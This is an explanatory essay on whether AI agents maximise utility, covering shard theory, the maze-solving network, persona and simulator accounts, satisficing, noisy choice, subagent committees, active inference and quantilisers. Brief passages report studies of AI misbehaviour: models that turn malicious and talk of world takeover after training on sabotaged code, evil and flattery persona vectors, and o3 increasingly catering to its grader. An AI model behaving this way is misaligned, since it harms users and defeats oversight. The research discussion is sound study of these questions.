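If the file has no name on it, deleting scores 3 and asking scores 1, so under the softmax rule at temperature 1 the agent deletes the file 88% of the time. If the file has a name on it, deleting scores −1 and asking scores 2, and the deletion rate falls to 5%. Together, the two habits determine these rates, and neither includes an estimate of how much anyone would miss the file.

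*Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview of the research programme, says that small shards may be just a trigger and a fixed response, while large ones can plan. In one of its examples, a person who dislikes their own egotism turns down a prestigious law school because going there would make them more egotistical. Their other shards steer them away from rewards that would strengthen the egotistical one. According to the overview, this choice would be mysterious if the person had a fixed utility function. But a maximiser could make the same choice if it predicted that attending would lead it to choose badly later, just as the courier's best plan depended on what the courier would do after reading the traffic report.

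### A network that wanted cheese, or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study that Turner supervised, describes the best-known experiment on these ideas. It examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead, much as the CoinRun agent ran past its coin.

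Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The network's target therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze.

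The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that weighed cheese against walking would care only about the steps, because it can't walk through walls. The researchers conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the network pursue it, as shard theory would predict. But a maximiser that estimated route lengths badly might show the same pattern.

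The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activations form 128 grids, and 11 of these seemed to track the position of the cheese. Replacing the values in those 11 grids with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes. Values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

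Two further interventions changed how likely the network was to go to each target. The researchers recorded its activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting the difference as the network ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. Both changes worked at the same time without interfering, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese difference didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference didn't reduce corner-seeking.

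These edits are weaker evidence against utility maximisation than they may seem. Subtracting the cheese numbers often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a maximiser that valued cheese would also ignore cheese it couldn't see. A maximiser with a false belief about where the cheese was would walk to the wrong place. The edits show that the network contains a movable representation of one target. Most of the evidence that its pursuit of that target depends on context comes from the 5,000 mazes.

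### Characters with goals in a network without them

The maze network learned entirely from rewards, whereas a language model first learns to predict text that millions of people wrote. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that such a model is best understood as playing a part. The paper draws on a 2022 proposal by the pseudonymous writer janus, which calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Given the opening of a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model continues it with what such an assistant would plausibly say.

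The model need not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, the model can still continue as any of the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

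A character can therefore have goals that the network lacks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a model continuing a story about two former colleagues. Linda wants David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants it himself, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model has to work out what each character wants and what they would do to get it. It would write Linda's next move as readily as David's, although their goals conflict, so no preference about who gets the job explains the whole text. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals, but they were writing about models trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning.

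*R²A* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula, which for a finite list of characters is:

P(action | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(action | character, context)

Suppose the context makes the model 90% likely to act as a careful administrator and 10% likely to act as a reckless one. The careful one would delete an unmarked file 2% of the time and the reckless one 70% of the time. The model then deletes the file in 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 8.8%, of its runs. If a joke earlier in the conversation makes the two characters equally likely, the rate rises to 36%, even though each character's own deletion rate stays the same. The formula describes behaviour, and the network need not contain separate parts for picking a character and acting it out.

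### The Assistant as a trained character

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further before deploying it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that this later training mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. In their view, the model learns from each training example what kind of person would give that response.

The learned-character account explains some odd results. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The same code had no such effect when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for flaws. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, but writing flawed code on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant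 called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, though its training contained no examples of such replies. Shard theory has more trouble explaining this result, because training never strengthened the habit of replying in German.

Researchers can also change a character from inside the network. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the difference between two averages:

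v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts and training data move the model along the same directions. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour of models after narrow training on bad examples. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

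Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much larger set of characters by having three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaging the activations for each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' default Assistant. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on a new identity. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen 3 32B normally called itself Qwen, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

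Much the same axis exists in models trained only to predict text. Pushing those models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Later training therefore seems to build on human characters the models have already learned.

The character can also drift without any intervention. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues then raised activations along the axis to a minimum level whenever they fell below it. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers to role-playing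 prompts by almost 60% without lowering their scores on four standard tests.

These interventions show that a model's identity and manners can change while the network's parameters stay the same, but they don't directly measure how the model ranks outcomes. One probe's ranking of tasks reversed when a model played an evil character, which comes closer to showing that preferences belong to the character.

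### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

If all the goals belong to the Assistant, they should disappear when the model writes someone else's lines. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to decide which of two tasks to assign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers one of the tasks, such as calculating the odds of a dice roll, and strongly dislikes the other, such as planning a mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to complete the user's sentence. With those two example tasks, it chose the side of the coin that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The tendency held on average over 50 versions of the message. Before its later training, the model usually gave each side about a 50% chance.

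Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues describe several views of what it might be instead. One is that the network has preferences of its own and only plays the Assistant. Another is that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The coin test can't distinguish these two views, because both predict that the coin will favour the dice problem.

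A system could also have an aim that none of its characters shares. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever the user seems bored. One character might care about history and another about jokes, but none about keeping anyone talking. Someone studying the characters one at a time would miss what the system as a whole was achieving.

In practice the Assistant is much more stable than a part in a story. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that only models with later training can recognise their own output, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that when an assistant makes plans for a user and carries them out by buying things and sending emails, there is little difference between playing the part and really doing it. If the Assistant kept the same goals in every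 conversation, an observer could predict its actions by treating it as a maximiser, even if the network had no goals of its own.

### Where the predictions differ

All these accounts can explain why the storage agent leaves a colleague's file alone when there is a name on it, but they predict different actions when the name is missing. Suppose the utility is 10 for freeing the space, −90 for destroying a file that someone needs, and 0 for leaving the disk full, and that one unmarked file in five belongs to somebody who needs it. Deleting the file has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. Checking first lowers utility by 1, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7. A maximiser with these utilities checks, even if it has never encountered an unmarked file. An agent with the two habits in the earlier table usually deletes the file, because nothing has triggered the habit of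 protecting it.

Changing an agent's persona is another test. If the agent maximises a fixed utility function, telling it to act like a reckless contractor shouldn't change how it ranks outcomes. But an agent that values following instructions may reasonably treat the new role as an instruction. A fairer test changes the character without an instruction, by steering the model's activations or having a long emotional conversation first, and then offers the same choice with the same information. The character account predicts that the choice will change, while a fixed utility function gives no reason to expect this.

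The character account also predicts that a model's choices will be correlated within a conversation. Suppose a model plays a cautious character in half of its conversations and a bold one in the other half. It then answers "yes" to each of two questions about gambling half the time, as if it were indifferent, but its two answers within a conversation always match. If the model were instead a random utility maximiser that drew new noise for each question, the answers would match only half the time. The tester would have to stop the model from copying its first answer, for example by asking each question in a separate copy of the same opening conversation.

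When two learned influences conflict, a maximiser's choice should depend on the stakes and the probability of each result, whereas a shard's influence depends on its trigger. In the maze, a tester could move a wall so that the cheese was closer in a straight line but the number of steps to the cheese and to the corner stayed the same. In the storage task, they could repeat the colleague's name or print it in larger letters without adding information about the file. If either change altered the choice, a utility function over outcomes would have to count straight-line distance or the way the name was printed as part of the outcome.

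### Objections and replies

A critic can always add such things to the outcome. The storage agent then has a utility function in which deleting a named file is bad and deleting an unmarked one is good, and the maze network has one in which nearby cheese is worth more. Shah's construction guarantees that some function of this kind will fit, but a short one can still be informative. "Cheese is worth more when it is close in a straight line" predicts behaviour in new mazes, so it should count as a real discovery about the network. It does not show whether cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are separate inside the network, which researchers tested by editing the activations.

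*Shard Theory* accepts part of this objection. It describes shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent too limited to represent the whole function, with each shard supplying one term. On this view, the two descriptions differ mainly for agents whose shards work badly together. Its example is a person who alternates between avoiding bars and binge drinking, depending on whether a drink is in sight.

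A more serious problem is that shard theory doesn't say how to count the shards in a network, or where one ends and another begins. This lets its supporters explain any surprising action afterwards by adding another shard. In the maze study, the researchers partly addressed this by identifying particular activations and predicting what would happen when they changed them. But they picked out the 11 grids by eye, and these didn't account for all of the network's cheese-seeking. The overview itself says that the theory probably won't work out, and that its competitors also have little support. Shard theory can't easily explain, for instance, why people get better at learning from old mistakes as they age.

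"Persona" is also a vague term, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. Such a persona may be formal at work and casual with friends, but its values must be consistent. This definition makes the persona account testable, but it also means that a well-defined persona could itself act as if it were maximising utility. The paper warns that the Assistant may instead be a patchwork of many speakers' values.

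The persona account can also be hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then immediately said it was correct, which an ordinary person wouldn't do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, like an author who can't write a scene. This is possible, but if every inhuman mistake is explained as a failed portrayal, no such mistake can be evidence against the account.

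Habits might also merge into stable goals as systems become more capable. AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Pope, opens with the question of whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a mishmash of context-dependent desires. According to the overview, shards that negotiated perfectly would together come close to maximising a single blended utility function. For example, the drinker's shards might agree on one glass of wine on Fridays, which could suit all of them better than alternating between abstinence and binges. A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* accepts the theory for very basic systems but wonders whether larger, longer-running ones will develop higher-level goals.

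One reply is that shards that can plan may avoid whatever would strengthen their rivals, as in the law school example, so several could persist. Another is that any rule the shards agree on has to satisfy each one only in the situations where it is active, which would leave the agent's behaviour elsewhere undetermined. Both replies assume that the agent has some control over what it learns. But developers choose most of a language model's training, and they could reward one aim in so many situations that it displaces the others.

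Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give networks more opportunity to develop goals outside any character. AlphaZero shows that this can happen, since it learned to pursue wins without human examples to imitate. They did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. But as o3's training went on, the model followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely on average across a range of tasks. Such a broad influence is less like a habit with a narrow trigger and more like a general goal.

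## Accounts that relax the rule of maximising

Shard theory and the character account replace a single utility function with several influences. Other accounts keep the assumption that an agent values outcomes but change how it chooses based on those values. Some contradict utility maximisation, while others describe the agent as maximising an altered quantity, such as utility minus a penalty for thinking. Researchers can use the latter to explain almost any failure to maximise utility, unless they measure or fix the penalty separately.

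### Stopping at a good-enough option

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time and memory "satisfice", meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose someone with an aspiration level of 70 plans to view three apartments, which they would rate 55, 74 and 90, in that order. They take the second and never see the third. A coding agent that stops at the first repair to pass every test follows the same rule, whereas best-of-n selection scores all n answers and picks the best.

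*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) writes satisficing as a utility function that equals 1 above the aspiration level and 0 otherwise. Taking the apartment rated 74 maximises this function, but waiting for the one rated 90 would too, so the function does not explain why the search stopped. An agent that maximised it would also, oddly, give up a certain 69 for a 10% chance of a 71 and a 90% chance of a 0.

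A cost of searching explains the stopping better. Suppose ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and each viewing costs the equivalent of 2 points. For someone who has found an 80, another viewing has a 20% chance of finding something better, by 10 points on average. The expected gain of 2 points equals the cost, so the best aspiration level is 80. It leads to an average of five viewings and an average final rating of 90, or 80 after costs, while levels of 60 and 90 both give 75 after costs. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) proves a related result, that when search time is limited, the best level is above the average reward but finite, even if searching is free.

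Someone who sets their level this way is maximising the rating minus the penalty for searching. Changing the penalty would distinguish them from someone with a fixed level, who is not maximising this quantity. If the penalty were 8 points per viewing, the best level would fall to 60, but a person with a fixed level of 80 would keep it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) found that a satisficing learner with too high a level never stops exploring. A maximiser that was penalised for each attempt would eventually settle for less.

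### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies this reasoning to thought itself. An agent chooses how to think so as to maximise:

expected utility of the resulting action − cost of the thinking

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the "value of computation", which is how much a piece of thinking is expected to improve a decision, minus the time and compute it uses. A coding agent, for example, should keep checking a repair only while the value of the next check is positive.

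This approach openly keeps maximisation but changes the quantity being maximised. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the cost of thinking becomes part of the agent's utility function. But an observer who can choose that cost freely can excuse any mistake by saying that further thought would have cost too much.

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reports evidence that language models adapt their reasoning to the task. The models had to work out which two variables in a list determined an outcome. They could test one pair after another, or use each observation to eliminate pairs. As the lists grew longer, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models switched from testing pairs to eliminating them.

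They switched less, or hardly at all, when elimination was less useful. Suppose there are 16 variables and half of them are "on" in an observation. One positive observation narrows the 120 possible pairs to 28 if the outcome requires both relevant variables to be on, but only to 64 if it requires exactly one to be on.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models can become resource-rational without being rewarded for saving effort. But they did not measure how demanding it is for a model to maintain a long list of candidates, and a model could have learned from its training text which method suits which kind of puzzle. They also acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect the model's limited ability to keep track of information rather than a decision about how to use its resources.

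Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *R³-Bench*. They gave models six problems at once, with a shared limit of 20% or 80% of the text or tool actions that the model would normally use. They had run each problem separately five times at each of several budget levels, so they could calculate which division of the budget would have solved the most problems. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and equalled it in the other. For example, under the 20% limit and without tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an average of 1.38 of six programming problems, while the best division would have solved 3.12.

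The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers picked the best division after seeing how the attempts turned out, which no model could know in advance. A model that solves a problem half the time will get it right in at least four of five attempts about 19% of the time, and the calculation favours such lucky cases.

A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers made three models try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them, and gave them no information about the answers or the difficulty. In programming, this raised the average number of problems solved from 2.60 to 4.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2.02 to 2.92 for GLM-5.2 and from 1.00 to 1.56 for Hy-3. In mathematics, it lowered the scores of two of the three. So at least in programming, the models had not been dividing their effort to solve as many problems as possible, since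 a simple rule improved their results.

### Treating noise as part of the rule

Noisy-choice accounts treat randomness as part of how an agent decides. The usual version is the softmax rule, which also maximises a quantity, namely expected utility plus a temperature, T, times the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, softmax has an expected utility of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 2.41. Always taking the best option totals only 2, because it has no entropy.

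Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted this rule to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made between insurance claims and between gambles on urns. The fitted parameter measures how closely choices follow expected utility. For GPT-4o's gambles, it fell from 110 to 52 as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, so some of the noise in the fitted rule comes from a setting the operator controls. Claude showed no clear trend, but for the insurance claims the study could have detected only a trend that roughly halved the parameter or more.

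If these systems maximise noisily, a noisy-maximising rule should also predict their choices better than a rule that ignores payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) tested this with a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Each player draws a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other's claim. The researchers fitted quantal response equilibrium, in which every player applies the softmax rule to expected payoffs and expects the others to do the same. It predicted new choices no better than a rule in which each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate.

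That is evidence against the noisy maximiser, but it is not decisive because the fitted formula used different payoffs from the actual game. The fixed rates were not very stable. When the researchers reworded the rules, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%.

Other departures from expected value are systematic. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that versions of prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight of nine models, partly because most models preferred a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff.

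Apparent noise can also come from how the researcher pools the data. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In the symmetric version, each player should pick each action half the time. With written reasoning, models in the matching role did choose each action in about half of their replies. But Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and the other five did so almost every time. The replies split evenly only because Foster reversed the order of the actions in half of the prompts.

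The models also responded to their own prizes when they should not have. In one game, the matching player wins $80 if both players choose the first action, $20 if both choose the second, and $10 otherwise. This player should still choose each action half the time, because any other mixture would let the opponent predict and exploit the choice. With written reasoning, all six models chose the $80 action in at least 95% of replies, as people do. Many of these replies first calculated the correct mixture. In one, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then reasoned that it had to pick one action.

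Foster also told the models what probabilities to use, to separate choosing a mixture from carrying it out. When the probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models almost always took the likelier action, even if its assigned probability was only 2/3. With a random-number tool, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. The randomness in how a model produces text is therefore a poor substitute for deliberately randomising.

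### A committee that must agree

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed, in *Why Subagents?*, that a system with incomplete preferences can behave like a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member objects. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth and a co-author, gives an example in which David and John share a pizza:

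| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, because both gain. They will not swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David objects. They also will not swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, because one of them would object each time.

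No money pump works on this committee. Suppose a trader charges for each swap and both members care about money. They accept a swap only if both are better off after paying, so no series of swaps can return them to their original pizza with less money, because that would leave both worse off.

Yet no single utility function over pizzas describes the committee. If refusing to swap in either direction meant indifference, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. But pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom, because the committee swaps mushroom for pepperoni. The committee is therefore a real alternative to the account on which the whole system maximises utility, even though each member does.

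Wentworth later decided that such a committee would not last. John could agree to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David allowed swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that without this deal they would get mushroom 40% of the time, and anchovy and pepperoni 30% each. They could allow each kind of swap with a probability that kept anchovy at 30%, lowered mushroom to 30% and raised pepperoni to 40%. David's average utility would rise from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1. Members who keep making such agreements end up with a complete ranking, and the committee becomes a utility maximiser.

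The argument shows that avoiding sure losses is easier than taking every available gain. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character who speaks for Wentworth's earlier view says that many real systems avoid sure losses but don't take every available gain. Thornley, who argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one decision rule, in which members veto any immediate loss without looking ahead.

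A machine would also need some way to make the agreement. If the members disagree about which swaps are likely, there may be no agreement that suits both. The post suggests that a designer or the training process could complete the preferences instead, which seems more plausible for a language model than bargaining between its parts.

Researchers could test the committee account on an AI agent by giving it one of two options at random and offering to swap it for the other. A committee that disagrees about the two would keep whichever it had, while a strict maximiser that preferred one would end up with that option regardless of which it was given. The theory is less clear about gambles, and Wentworth called extending it to uncertain outcomes a wide-open problem.

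### Choosing actions for what they reveal

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference as a theory of how living things perceive and act, and researchers also use it to build artificial agents. The agent's preferences take the form of probabilities, with higher ones for the observations it would like to make. It tends to choose plans with low expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) defines, in words, as:

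expected free energy = −(expected information gain + expected log probability of the observations under the agent's preferences)

Information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the world. Suppose a courier's preferences give a delivery a probability of 0.9 and a failure 0.1. One road always leads to a delivery. A new road has an 80% chance of being open, and the courier will find out by driving it:

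| Road | Expected log preference | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| New | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The courier favours the new road. A utility maximiser that cared only about deliveries would take the known road, unless what it learned on the new one might help with later trips. The traffic report in the earlier example was valuable to a maximiser for the same reason. Active inference gives the information value even if this is the courier's last delivery. With a stronger preference for delivery, 0.99 against 0.01, the courier takes the known road, which scores 0.01 against the new road's 0.43 (lower is better).

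Without the information gain, the formula becomes expected utility, with the log probabilities as utilities (*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, 2024). If the agent has no preferences, only the information gain remains (*Sophisticated Inference*, 2020). Some supporters therefore describe expected utility theory as a special case of active inference. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) points out that the two theories start from different first principles, though it connects them through a model of maximisation with limited information processing.

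Active inference is best understood as optimising an altered quantity. The change is substantial because information gain depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens. Assigning a single utility to each delivery and each failure therefore cannot make the courier prefer the new road.

The evidence about machines mostly concerns agents that researchers built to follow the theory. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites studies in which such agents often performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on standard tests. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues simulated agents that solve a three-ball puzzle by seeking the observations that would best reveal its rules. These results show that the method can work, but they are not evidence that a feed ranker or a language model trained in the usual way minimises expected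 free energy.

### Proposals for how machines should choose

Two further accounts concern how developers should build machines, so the choices of current systems cannot refute them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences or of everyone's preferences added together. A tax assistant built this way would not claim a false deduction, even if the client wanted the money and was unlikely to be caught.

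A designer could approximate the norm by giving false deductions a large negative utility. But as with a planner's limit on collision risk, no fixed penalty reproduces the norm exactly, because a large enough refund would still justify a small chance of a false claim.

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *New paper* (2015), ranks ordinary actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction, q. It is meant to limit the damage when a utility function leaves out something important. MIRI's example of such an omission is a program that maximises its winnings on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

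Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary trading plans, all equally common, and the most profitable one would crash the market. A maximiser always picks it. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it causes a crash 1% of the time. It makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was among ordinary plans, which here means ten times. The quantiliser usually earns less than the maximiser.

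Quantilisation is also a form of maximisation, since no other policy within the tenfold limit has a higher expected utility. Best-of-n selection, which language-model developers already use, has a similar effect to quantilisation when n is small. If a program draws ten of the trading plans at random, with replacement, and takes the most profitable, it picks the disastrous one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it picks that plan 63% of the time.
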